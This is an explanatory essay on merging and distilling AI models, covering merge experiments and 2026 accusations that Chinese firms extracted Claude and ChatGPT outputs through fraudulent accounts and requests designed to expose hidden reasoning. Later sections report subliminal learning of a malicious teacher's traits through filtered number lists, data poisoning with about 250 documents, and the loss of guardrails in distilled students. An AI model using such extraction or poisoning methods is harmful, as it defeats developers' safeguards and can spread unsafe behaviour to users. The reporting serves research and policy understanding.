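Models trimmed to the largest 20% of their changes performed about as well as before. The table gives an example with three invented weights and assumes that trimming removes the change of 0.02 but keeps the larger ones.

| Japanese model's change | Maths model's change | Programming model's change | Plain average | TIES |
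|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.60 | 0 | +0.20 | +0.60 |
| +0.30 | +0.30 | +0.30 | +0.30 | +0.30 |
| −0.50 | +0.60 | +0.02 | +0.04 | +0.60 |

In the first row, TIES keeps the maths change, which averaging dilutes. In the last row, it keeps the maths change by discarding the Japanese one, so the merged model may lose some of its ability in Japanese.

In one of Yadav and colleagues' tests, specialists made from the language model T5-large scored an average of 88.8 on their own tasks. Averaging their weights produced a model that scored 59.6, and TIES produced one that scored 76.9. A single model trained on all the tasks together scored 88.1, so one model could hold all the skills, and merging lost some of them.

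Routing avoids this loss by keeping the specialists intact and sending each question to the one trained for it. If the specialists are adapters on a shared base, this takes little extra memory, since the computer stores the base only once. But something has to decide which specialist gets each question. Routing also doesn't blend skills, so a maths problem in Japanese would go to a model good at maths or one good at Japanese.

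### Searching for a good merge

In 2024 the Tokyo company Sakana AI automated merging and tested the method on Japanese maths. *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (Akiba, Shing and colleagues, 2024) describes how they merged one Japanese model with two English maths models, all fine-tuned from the same base, Mistral 7B. They used a variant of TIES that also drops some changes at random and enlarges the rest to compensate. For each parent, a search program adjusted how strongly to apply its changes and what share of them to keep, six numbers in all. The program tried 1,000 settings and scored each resulting model on 1,069 problems. The researchers then tested the best model on 250 other problems. An answer counted as correct only if the final number was right and the reasoning was in Japanese.

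| Model | Japanese maths problems solved |
|---|---|
| Japanese parent | 9.6% |
| First maths parent | 18.4% |
| Second maths parent | 30.0% |
| TIES merge without the search | 4.4% |
| Merge by the TIES variant without the search | 35.2% |
| Best parent after further training on the 1,069 problems | 43.2% |
| Merge found by the search | 52.0% |

The merged model solved problems that none of its three parents had solved. This is strong evidence that capabilities can transfer between models with a common base, and ordinary fine-tuning on the same problems did not match the gain. With different merge settings, however, the same parents could produce a model far worse than any of them. In a related test, the score fell from 50.0% to 40.8% when Akiba and colleagues added eight irrelevant models to the pool, so a system that absorbed every rival could become worse.

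The search evolved recipes for combining a fixed set of parents. In a later Sakana method, M2N2, the models themselves form a changing population. Abrantes, Lange and Tang (2025), in *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion*, made the models compete for training examples. Each example carries a fixed reward, which the models that solve it share:

fitness of model i = Σ_j c_j × s_ij / z_j,

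where s_ij is model i's score on example j, z_j is the population's total score on that example, and c_j is the reward available. If ten models solve a problem worth 1 point, each gets 0.1. A model that solves five problems nobody else can solve therefore earns as much as one that solves 50 such crowded problems.

The method picks a first parent by fitness and a second by "attraction", which favours a model that succeeds where the first parent fails. It then cuts both lists of weights at a random point and blends them, reversing the proportions after the cut, for example from 70% of the first parent to 30%. If the child outscores the worst model in the population, it replaces that model.

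Abrantes and colleagues tested M2N2 on a maths specialist and a web-shopping specialist, both fine-tuned from Llama 2 7B, in three runs with a population of 15.

| Model | Maths | Web shopping | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths parent | 74.2 | 0.0 | 37.1 |
| Shopping parent | 6.3 | 88.9 | 47.6 |
| M2N2 merge | 40.2 | 86.8 | 63.5 |

The merged model averages much higher than either parent, but its maths score is only a little over half the maths parent's. A router that sent maths to one parent and shopping to the other would average 81.6. Choosing partners by attraction added only 0.5 points, less than the variation between runs.

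Competition helped by keeping the population varied. In a separate experiment with small networks that recognise handwritten digits, weaker competition gave faster progress at first, but the population settled on worse solutions. In M2N2, only models still in the population could become parents, so a model replaced by a better child could no longer pass on its weights or abilities. Both Sakana methods are breeder scenarios, since people chose the tests that decided which models survived.

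### When a merge beats its parents

*The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, by Giorgio Gilestro, a biologist at Imperial College London, examines when merging helps and whether the gains last over several generations. Its first language-model experiments use three adapters on one unchanged base model, each trained on list puzzles, string puzzles or arithmetic. A program marks every answer right or wrong, and the overall score covers all three kinds of task.

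| Tasks | Size of base model (weights) | Training runs | Best specialist | Merge | Routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.5 billion | 5 | 0.59 | 0.65 | Better than averaging |
| Easy | 7 billion | 3 | 0.81 | 0.87 | Level with averaging |
| Hard | 7 billion | 3 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.50 |

On the easy tasks, merging showed the Fisher–Muller advantage of combining different lineages, and only the merged models were competent at all three kinds of task. The result also held for SmolLM2, a different laboratory's model with 1.7 billion weights, where the merge scored 0.66 and the best specialist 0.61 over five runs. But beating the best specialist overall is fairly easy, because each specialist had trained for only one kind of task, and a merge can win by being passable at all three.

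Routing is a tougher comparison, and it beat averaging on the hard tasks in every run. With SmolLM2, routing scored 0.33 on these tasks, while averaging scored 0.17, lower than the best specialist. Gilestro attributes the pattern to how much the specialist adapters add to the base model. The 7-billion-weight base could already do the easy tasks fairly well, so diluting what the adapters had learned did almost no harm. On hard tasks, the adapters supplied skills that the base lacked, and averaging weakened those skills.

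This is a serious problem for the absorption argument, because a rival's most valuable abilities are the ones the winner cannot already approximate. Engineers can reduce the problem by making many merges with different proportions and keeping the one that tests best. On hard tasks, this method beat a merge with proportions fixed in advance in every run, including one where the fixed merge failed badly.

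### Six generations of merging

The absorption argument depends on gains accumulating over many rounds. Gilestro tested this with three lineages of adapters on a base model with 1.5 billion weights. In each of six generations, every lineage learned one new skill from a public dataset, such as answering science questions or working out what a pronoun refers to. It continued training from its parent's adapter on 300 new examples, plus 150 from earlier skills to prevent forgetting. Depending on the rule, it could then merge with a partner in whichever proportion (50:50, 30:70 or 70:30) did best on a validation set.

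The three lineages learned the same six skills in different orders, so early on a partner knew skills that a lineage had not yet studied. By the end, all three had studied all six. The final scores cover all six skills and come from three runs of each rule.

| Rule | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Never merge | 0.80 |
| Merge only if the child beats the unchanged parent | 0.79 |
| Merge in the early generations, then stop | 0.79 |
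| Always merge with the lineage's own ancestor from three generations back | 0.66 |
| Always merge with another current lineage | 0.27 |

Lineages that always merged with a current partner kept pace with the non-merging lineages for three generations, then fell from 0.65 to 0.27. They failed to gain from their partners and also lost skills they had learned themselves. Lineages that could decline a merge led those that never merged early on, by 0.68 to 0.60. They refused 44% of merges at first and all of them by the end, and their lead disappeared.

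Gilestro also ran a version in which the lowest-scoring lineage restarted after each generation as a copy of the highest-scoring one. This raised the average early on but made almost no difference to the final scores, which were 0.804 without merging and 0.793 with optional merging. The copy replaced the losing lineage's adapter, so the winner spread without absorbing anything from it.

The design favoured lineages that worked alone, since the schedule eventually taught every skill to every lineage. One model that learned all six skills by itself also reached 0.80, which seems to be about as much as one adapter could hold. Merging might matter more if a rival had a skill that the winner could not learn itself, for example because the training data were secret. The experiment is better evidence about the danger of compulsory merging than about how much selective merging could achieve.

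### Why merges fail

Two models can do exactly the same thing and still merge badly, because a network's hidden units, the intermediate values it calculates between input and output, have no fixed order. Suppose a tiny network takes two positive numbers, x and y. Its first unit copies x, its second copies y, and its output is three times the first unit plus the second. Another network has the same units in the opposite order, so its first unit copies y, its second copies x, and its output is the first unit plus three times the second. Both networks calculate 3x + y.

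If an engineer averages the weights of two networks that have the same two hidden units in opposite order, each merged unit becomes half of x plus half of y, and the output multiplies each unit by 2. The merged network therefore calculates 2x + 2y and can no longer treat x and y differently. Swapping the two units and their connections in one parent before merging, which is called alignment, fixes this completely.

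Alignment cannot repair a merge between models that have learned to answer the same question differently. Suppose one model answers true-or-false questions with "yes" or "no" and another answers them with "1" or "2". Each convention works on its own, but a merged model can give only one answer at a time, so it must break at least one of them. Similarly, genes that are harmless separately can be harmful together in a hybrid.

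Gilestro separated the two causes with small image classifiers, measuring how much worse a merged network performed than the two networks averaged to make it. When the two had learned the same task from different random starts, alignment reduced this gap from 0.04 to 0.001. When they had learned conflicting labels for the same images, alignment reduced it only from 0.502 to 0.497. As the share of conflicting labels rose, the merged network's accuracy fell from 0.97 to 0.03.

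Long separate training did not cause this damage when the models had not learned conflicting behavior. Pairs of networks were trained separately on different classes of image for up to 6.4 times as long as the original training. Each network scored about 0.50 alone, and the merged network scored 0.955. Language-model adapters for unrelated tasks merged better after longer training, with scores rising from 0.76 after one pass through the data to 0.95 after twelve. But when two adapters had learned opposite ways to answer an instruction such as "sort this list" without a stated direction, the merged adapter scored between 0.02 and 0.16 on those questions, while each original scored about 0.24.

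Other researchers have found that long specialised training makes merging work less well, and Abrantes and colleagues consider merging impractical once models have changed a lot from their base model. The findings may differ because Gilestro used small networks and small adapters. A developer that retrains every weight of a large model for months may change it in ways these tests did not cover.

Conflicting answers also do not fully explain the collapse over six generations. Two of the six skills used clashing answer formats, so Gilestro ran one version in which every lineage learned that pair in the first two generations and another in which every lineage learned it in the last two. Compulsory merging failed in both, with final scores of 0.28 and 0.39, and in the second version the decline began before the clashing pair was introduced. Something else that grows over the generations must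 contribute. It could be the age of the adapters or the number of skills in each, but the experiment did not separate these two effects.

### Predicting the damage

If conflicting answers spoil merges, asking both parent models the same questions beforehand should reveal the risk. Gilestro tried this on 39 pairs of specialist models. Some pairs had learned contradictory conventions, some had trained on the same questions without contradiction, and some had trained for different lengths of time on unrelated tasks. Gilestro measured the damage from each merge by how much worse the merged model performed than if each task had gone to the parent trained for it.

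Damage tended to be greater in pairs that disagreed more often, with a rank correlation of 0.45 (1 would mean that ranking the pairs by disagreement also ranked them exactly by damage, and 0 that it was no help). The correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.40 when predicting damage for a kind of pair left out of the analysis. Counting only confident disagreements hardly improved the correlation, even though a disagreement is harmless if one parent is guessing.

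The distance between the parents' weights had no detectable relation to the damage. In an initial set of pairs, the best predictor seemed to be how similar in direction the two parents' weight changes were, with a correlation of 0.60. That set contained no pairs that shared training questions without conflicting. After Gilestro added some, the correlation fell to 0.03, so the original correlation had probably reflected shared training data rather than incompatibility.

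A correlation of 0.45 is too weak to guarantee that any particular merge will work, and 39 pairs are too few to establish that disagreement predicts better than every alternative. Measuring disagreement could still save money, because it requires only the models' answers. A company considering buying a failing rival's weights could first question the rival's model through its public service.

### Partners without a common base

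Most of these results come from models with a shared base, but large developers usually train their own base models. Researchers have only begun to merge models with different bases. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists merging across different architectures (network layouts, including the number and width of layers) as a research opportunity and notes a few first steps.

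The easier case is two models that share an architecture but were trained separately from the start. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) extended alignment to large language models. Besides renumbering units, its method rotates and rescales the internal values of both models without changing either model's behaviour. A training procedure looks for the rotations that make the averaged model work best.

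For two Pythia models with a billion weights each, ordinary averaging raised the prediction error, or loss, by as much as 4.60, and the new method reduced this increase to 0.23. An increase of 4.60 multiplies perplexity, a measure of the model's uncertainty about the next word, by about 100, while an increase of 0.23 multiplies it by about 1.26. The method worked less well for OLMo models with 7 billion weights, where the gap stayed much larger. Even a gap of zero would mean only that the merged model was as good as its parents on average, so the experiment is better evidence that merging can transfer capabilities than that it can improve them. The method also requires the two models to have compatible dimensions and compatible ways of dividing text into words and word fragments.

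Models of different sizes have different numbers of weights, so their weights can't be averaged directly. In *Rethinking Heterogeneous LLM Merging*, Fan, Hou and colleagues (2026) either padded the smaller model with extra weights that hardly affect its behaviour or cut the larger one down, and then averaged the two. Merging Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion weights, which scored 0.704 and 0.742 on a set of benchmarks, produced a model that scored 0.753. Performance collapsed unless one of the models supplied less than about 10% of the mixture.

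The second model's contribution is so small that its knowledge may not explain the gain, since slightly disturbing a model's weights can sometimes improve its score by luck. Fan and colleagues checked this by adding random noise of similar size to a model with 3 billion weights. On a test of school maths problems, the original model scored 0.657, the version with noise 0.681 and the merge 0.703. Noise alone therefore produced about half of the improvement on that test, although it did far less well on a test of logical inference.

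In a follow-up, *Exploring Heterogeneous Model Merging Approach for Complex Knowledge Transfer*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) mixed 0.5% to 2.5% of various Qwen3 specialists into a Qwen2.5 model. The best average score for ranking search results rose from 13.75 to 15.17, but noise alone raised it to 14.52. The programming tests give better evidence of transfer, because the average score rose from 58.61 to 60.18, while noise lowered it slightly. However, all Qwen models come from one developer, and the researchers suggest that the models' related designs may help the method work.

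In *Transport and Merge*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) combined models from different developers. They run the same texts through both models and record which units become active together. Units that respond to similar texts probably have similar functions, so the method uses these matches to convert the larger model's weights to the smaller model's layout. It then changes only the units that were most active. When the researchers added part of a Qwen model with 7 billion weights to a Llama finance model with 1 billion, the finance model's average score on three business subjects rose from 0.32 to 0.34, and to 0.35 after further training. In tests on Malay, the method worked best when the larger model contributed around 5–15%.

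More training can transfer more of a skill from one model to another. In *Can Heterogeneous Language Models Be Fused?*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a separate network that takes a Qwen adapter as input and computes corrections to a Llama adapter. They tested it on extracting names, relationships and other information from text.

| Model | Average score (F1) |
|---|---|
| Qwen specialist | 84.4 |
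| Llama specialist trained directly on each task | 78.4 |
| Llama model with corrections from the Qwen adapter | 71.4 |
| Llama model taught by distillation | 63.2 |

The transfer beat the distillation method but left the Llama model well behind the Qwen specialist. Training a Llama specialist directly also worked better than the transfer, so anyone with enough examples of the task would have had little reason to absorb the skill from Qwen. The transfer network also needed some examples from related tasks.

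Models with a common base therefore meet the transfer condition, and they meet the gain condition when someone chooses the parents carefully and tests the results. Researchers have shown partial transfer between small models from different developers, with modest gains. No experiment described here comes close to showing one leading company's model acquiring another's best abilities through merged weights.

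The tests also measured gains mostly by benchmark scores, but judging whether absorption benefits the winner also requires counting any unwanted aims it takes in. Li and Shen warn that a merged model may inherit unsafe behaviour, biases and memorised private material from its parents, and that merging can hide where these came from. Fan, Hou and colleagues left safety tests of their merged models to future work.

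A company that obtained a rival's weights could avoid most of these difficulties by running the rival's model unchanged alongside its own and sending each question to whichever model answers it better. The two models would exchange only text, so their architectures would not have to match. However, the company would have to pay to run both, and the next version of its own model would not inherit the rival's abilities, because they would remain in a separate model.

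## Copying a rival's abilities from its outputs

A company that can't get a rival's weights can often still query the rival's model and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. The model being trained is called the student, and the model that supplies the answers is called the teacher. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body set up by leading AI developers, describes distillation as a cheap way to move skills from a large model to a small one with little loss. Developers routinely distill their own models to make versions that are cheaper to run. Since early 2025, American companies have accused Chinese companies of distilling American models without permission, and the accusations multiplied in 2026.

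### Learning from probabilities

A language model gives every possible next word a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), trained students to match these probabilities instead of just the teacher's top answer. If z_i is the teacher's score for answer i, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T),

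where T is the temperature. At T = 1, these are the model's ordinary probabilities. A higher temperature flattens them, so unlikely answers get a larger share. The student calculates its own probabilities, q_i, at the same temperature, and training adjusts its weights to reduce the loss

L = T² × Σ_i p_i ln(p_i / q_i).

The loss is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. The factor T² offsets the effect of a higher temperature, which makes each training adjustment smaller by roughly the same factor.

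Suppose a teacher reads a patient's symptoms and scores three possible diagnoses.

| Diagnosis | Teacher's score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flu | 4 | 86.7% | 66.5% |
| Covid-19 | 2 | 11.7% | 24.5% |
| Hay fever | 0 | 1.6% | 9.0% |

Suppose two student models, Anna's and Ben's, both give flu a probability of 86.7% at T = 1. Anna's model matches the teacher's probabilities for the other two diagnoses, but Ben's swaps them, giving hay fever 11.7%. If the training data contain only the label "flu", both models have the same loss. If the data contain the teacher's probabilities, the loss is 0 for Anna's model and 0.20 for Ben's. At T = 2, the loss for Ben's model rises to 0.62, so a higher temperature puts more weight on how the teacher ranks the wrong answers.

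A network can learn from those rankings to recognise something it has never seen. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean trained a small network on a larger one's probabilities for images of handwritten digits, but left out every image of a 3. The small network at first guessed 3 too rarely. After they adjusted one setting to correct this, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probability the larger network gave to 3 for images of other digits.

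### When only the text is visible

A rival's public service may show only text, without the probabilities. For a short question, a developer can estimate them by asking many times. In 1,000 replies, the teacher above would answer "flu" about 867 times and "Covid-19" about 117 times. This doesn't work for long answers because there are too many possible answers, so the student trains on the teacher's text as it would on a human expert's and becomes more likely to write each word that the teacher wrote.

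That works much better when the text includes the teacher's reasoning. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1*, a paper about a large model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek collected about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions to reasoning problems, and used them to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

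| Model | Competition maths | Graduate-level science | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Llama student, 70 billion weights | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen student, 32 billion | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen student, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen without a teacher, 32 billion | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |

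The model without a teacher was trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. It did much worse than the distilled model of the same size. For a model that small, copying worked better and took less computing power. The students still fell short of the teacher, and the smallest failed to pick up most of the teacher's skill. But distillation did transfer skills between models from different developers, which merging has done only in part.

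A student model can also pick up a teacher's style more easily than its knowledge. Gudibande and colleagues, in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), trained small models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70% of the imitators' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better, but the imitators improved little on tests of material the copied answers did not cover. Starting from a more capable base model helped more than collecting more answers.

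The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Distillation did poorly in Chen and colleagues' test of extracting information from text. But *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, describes in-house experiments in which distillation substantially improved coding, reasoning and tool use. Students also became better at dangerous biology and computer-security tasks, even when the copied exchanges contained little about those subjects. Anthropic's explanation is that students acquire general reasoning, which helps with nearly every task. The report gives no scores, so the size of the effect is hard to judge. The two findings are compatible if weak students mostly learn the teacher's style, while strong students, which already have the knowledge, learn how to use it.

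A teacher model can grade a student's answers as well as supply answers to imitate. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), DeepSeek had Claude grade answers for use in reinforcement learning, and distillers also collect tens of thousands of tasks for a student to practise on. A student that practises this way learns from its own attempts, so it could surpass the teacher if the teacher can recognise better answers than it can write.

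### The accusations of 2026

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI wrote to a US House committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American models, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. That month, Google said that a single campaign had sent more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini model, The Decoder reported. According to Mint's *American labs say China's AI tigers are copycats*, Google called this theft of intellectual property but did not say who was responsible.

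On 23 February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of a request and its reply. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that in June Anthropic also accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting some 28 million responses.

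By September, Anthropic was describing campaigns by seven Chinese companies and gave figures for five of them:

| Company accused | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Accounts mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in one of two groups |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | No figure |
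| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |

The totals are misleading because they cover very different lengths of time. DeepSeek's works out to about 860,000 exchanges a day and Moonshot's to about 250,000. The other two companies were MiniMax and SenseTime. According to Anthropic, SenseTime had bought records of other people's conversations with Claude.

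*OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that OpenAI named Moonshot on 30 September. OpenAI's figures are smaller and its attribution more cautious. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* reports up to 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. OpenAI then looked further and found more than 15,000 users with similar requests. The requests were designed to reveal the normally hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models. OpenAI said that Moonshot had not broken into its systems. It linked a core group of users to Moonshot but was unsure whether everyone involved belonged to one group.

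Business Today raises the possibility that this material helped train Moonshot's Kimi K3, but most of it was probably collected too late. The campaign began on 1 July and grew later in the month, while Moonshot released K3 on 16 July. Answers collected on the 24th could only help a later model.

The US government has made its own accusations. In April, a White House memo said that such campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In July, the White House technology official Michael Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had distilled K3 from Anthropic's model, but CyberScoop reported that he did not explain how the government knew. On 8 September, a joint advisory from the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused DeepSeek,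 Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of such campaigns and said that Chinese officials were "likely" aware of them, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

The advisory and Anthropic do not fully agree about K3. According to Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026), the advisory alleges that Moonshot trained K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's top public model at the time. Anthropic says Moonshot's campaign was among those aimed at its Opus models, a different line.

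### The replies

In July, Moonshot denied that distillation explained K3's performance and credited its changes to the model's architecture. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, reports that researchers also pointed to the lack of evidence, and some to K3's technical innovations. DeepSeek had not publicly answered OpenAI's accusation by late February, according to Liu (2026), in *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*. The Next Web got no reply from any of the six companies in the September advisory.

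China's Ministry of Commerce has answered for the accused Chinese companies. In a statement translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, it said that the accusations lacked evidence and applied a double standard, because many American companies had distilled Chinese models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observes that the ministry denies that Chinese companies did this while arguing that everyone does. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that on 9 September the ministry called distillation a neutral technique and a common way for models to learn from one another, and promised countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies.

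Computer Weekly points out that many people have accused the same American companies of training on others' work without permission. This affects how much sympathy the accusers deserve, but not whether the copying happened.

### How much the copying explains

The number of exchanges measures access, but doesn't show what a student model gained from it. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) makes the same objection to using the published figures to judge China's AI sector as a whole.

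People close to the matter disagree about how much distillation has contributed to Chinese models' progress. The September advisory calls it "the core, not merely a supplement" of how the six companies build models, and says that DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the cost of the data it obtained by distillation. An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had caught up as far as they had. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports both views and also says that distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities. Moonshot, which denied the accusation, said when it launched K3 that the model still trailed Claude Fable 5 and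 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

Anthropic has an interest in the answer too. It supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, and it argued in February that Chinese progress does not prove the restrictions have failed, because that progress depends "in significant part" on American models.

A better test would be to cut off the supply of outputs and see what happens to the models trained on them, and something like this began in the autumn. In October, Anthropic said that early results showed its new safeguards cutting the data distillers could collect by 90% to 99%, according to EconoTimes. In late November, people familiar with the companies told Reuters that safeguards had slowed both Z.ai and Moonshot. Partly for this reason, Z.ai missed its planned release of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month. The Business Times' version of the story, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown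 threaten Chinese AI model development*, also reports that Moonshot has begun distilling models from Google and Meta as OpenAI's and Anthropic's become harder to use.

This is fair evidence that distillation was worth a lot to both companies, but it is a poor measure of how much. The sources are anonymous, and new American limits on computing power, which took effect on 19 November, could cause further delays. Z.ai also released another model, GLM-5.4, in the same week, and says a new design lets it match models three or four times its size.

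### The leader as teacher

In nearly all these cases, the alleged copier targeted a rival that was ahead of it, not one that had failed. Anthropic says that when it released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to that model within 24 hours. Moonshot likewise turned to Google and Meta because their latest releases had made their models attractive to copy.

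Defeat would usually make distillation harder. Distillation trains one model on another's outputs, and a bankrupt company's model stops producing them when its servers are shut down. Rivals would be left with any weights the company had published or sold and any outputs other people had saved.

Saved answers can also pass an ability on to later models. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that a team can save the answer to one expensive query to an American model and train on it repeatedly. The Straits Times reports that in November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model into 10,750 training examples in two languages for a Qwen model. The researchers warned that too much distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. According to Anthropic, Alibaba distilled Claude's abilities into three successive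 versions of Qwen. If so, the inheritance condition held, at least for those versions.

Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presented the replies as their own models' work. It says Moonshot passed on almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. This alone is not absorption, because the company loses the ability as soon as the other company blocks it. It is closer to what the parasites in Tierra did, which was to run a neighbour's copying code because they had none of their own. But Anthropic says that both companies also saved such exchanges for training, which would build the ability into their own models.

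### Taking abilities without aims

A company that distils a rival presumably wants its skill at programming but not its loyalties. There are signs that distillation can copy the skill without the loyalties. Anthropic says that its safeguards do not carry over to a distilled model. This makes sense because some of them are separate programs that check requests to Claude, and a student model trained on thousands of programming answers has few refusals to imitate. The White House made a similar complaint about lost guardrails in its memo.

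Copiers can also choose what to learn. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek had Claude write "censorship-safe" replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to steer away from such topics. If so, DeepSeek used Claude's writing skill for its own purposes. A copier could similarly delete every answer in which the rival model recommends products from the company that made it.

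Deleting such answers works only for aims that show in the text. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues found that a teacher model can pass on a trait through seemingly unrelated data. They instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded replies that contained anything but numbers in the required format, then trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining lists. The original model named owls as its favourite animal 12% of the time, while the copy trained on the numbers did so more than 60% of the time.

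In a more worrying version of the experiment, the teacher had become generally malicious after training on insecure code. Cloud and colleagues removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from the teacher's output before training the student on it. The student still gave harmful answers to nearly 10% of ordinary open questions, compared with less than 1% for students of normal teachers.

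A model with two weights shows how this can happen. Each question is a pair of numbers, and the model answers by multiplying each number by the matching weight and adding the results. The base model's weights are both 0, and further training has moved the teacher's to 1 and 2. A student starts from the same base and trains on a single question, with the numbers 1 and 1. The teacher answers 1 + 2 = 3. Training raises the student's two weights equally until it also answers 3, so both become 1.5. On a new question with the numbers 0 and 1, the teacher answers 2 and the student answers 1.5, although the student never trained on that question or a similar one.

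A student that starts from a different base can learn to match the teacher on the training question without copying its other behavior. If the student's weights start at 5 and −5, the same training moves them to 6.5 and −3.5. It then gives the teacher's answer of 3 to the training question, but answers −3.5 to the new one.

Cloud and colleagues proved a general version of this for small training steps. If d is the teacher's change from the shared base, and J records how the outputs respond to each weight, the student's step is proportional to JᵀJd. Its overlap with the teacher's change is

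d · JᵀJd = |Jd|²,

which can never be negative. Whatever questions the student trains on, the step does not take it away from the teacher.

Consistent with the theory, hidden traits passed reliably in experiments when the teacher and student came from the same base model, and mostly failed to pass otherwise. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which apparently began from the same weights, could pass traits to each other. In a test with small networks, a student trained only on its teacher's irrelevant outputs for images of random noise recognised more than half of a set of handwritten digits. A student whose starting weights differed from the teacher's learned nothing useful.

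A company with its own base model can therefore copy a rival's skills with less risk of copying its hidden traits. DeepSeek's reasoning passed to Llama models because the meaning was in the text, whereas a hidden preference, such as a fondness for owls, passes mostly between models that share a base. Merging doesn't separate skills from hidden traits in this way, because the models that merge best share a base. Even when training on outputs, a different base gives only partial protection. It doesn't stop a model from learning aims that the text expresses, and a long record of reasoning can express preferences too subtly for a reviewer to notice.

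A small number of bad examples may be enough to corrupt the copier's model. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* cites a finding that about 250 documents were enough to install a rare behaviour in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, though the largest trained on 20 times as much data as the smallest. If a million answers were all tainted, a reviewer who caught 99.9% of them would still let 1,000 through. The teacher's owner may also spoil the data on purpose, so an absorbed skill could contain deliberate faults. The September advisory recommends that American companies subtly alter their replies to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web objects that innocent customers would sometimes get worse answers without being able to tell.

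### How rare abilities disappear

A student model picks up its teacher model's common abilities more reliably than its rare ones, even when the teacher's outputs are honest. If an ability appears in one answer in 1,000, there is a 37% chance that a training set of 1,000 answers contains no example of it (0.999^1,000). Later models trained on that student's output will then lack the ability too, and will lose other rare abilities in the same way. Researchers call this process model collapse.

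Giorgio Gilestro modelled the process as genetic drift, the random loss of rare gene variants in a small population. Each generation, a child learns from n samples of its parent's output, plus m examples of real data that someone has checked. Gilestro measures diversity as the chance that two randomly chosen samples show different items, where an item might be a fact or an ability. Without real data, diversity shrinks by a factor of 1 − 1/n per generation, so with 200 samples it halves about every 138 generations. With real data, it settles at a stable level. When the real examples are a small minority, the share of the original diversity that survives is about

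2m / (2m + 1).

One real example per generation keeps two-thirds of the diversity, and ten keep about 95%. Neither figure depends on the number of copied answers, so ten real examples preserve as much diversity among a million copied answers as among 200. Conservation biologists have a similar rule of thumb, that one migrant per generation is enough to keep a small population from becoming too uniform.

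Overall diversity can appear high while a particular ability has almost no protection. The chance that at least one of m real examples shows an ability of frequency p is about 1 − e^(−mp). If an ability appears once in 10,000 examples, ten real examples give only a 0.1% chance per generation of including it. Even 10,000 real examples give a 63% chance, and the child can still fail to learn an ability it has seen only once.

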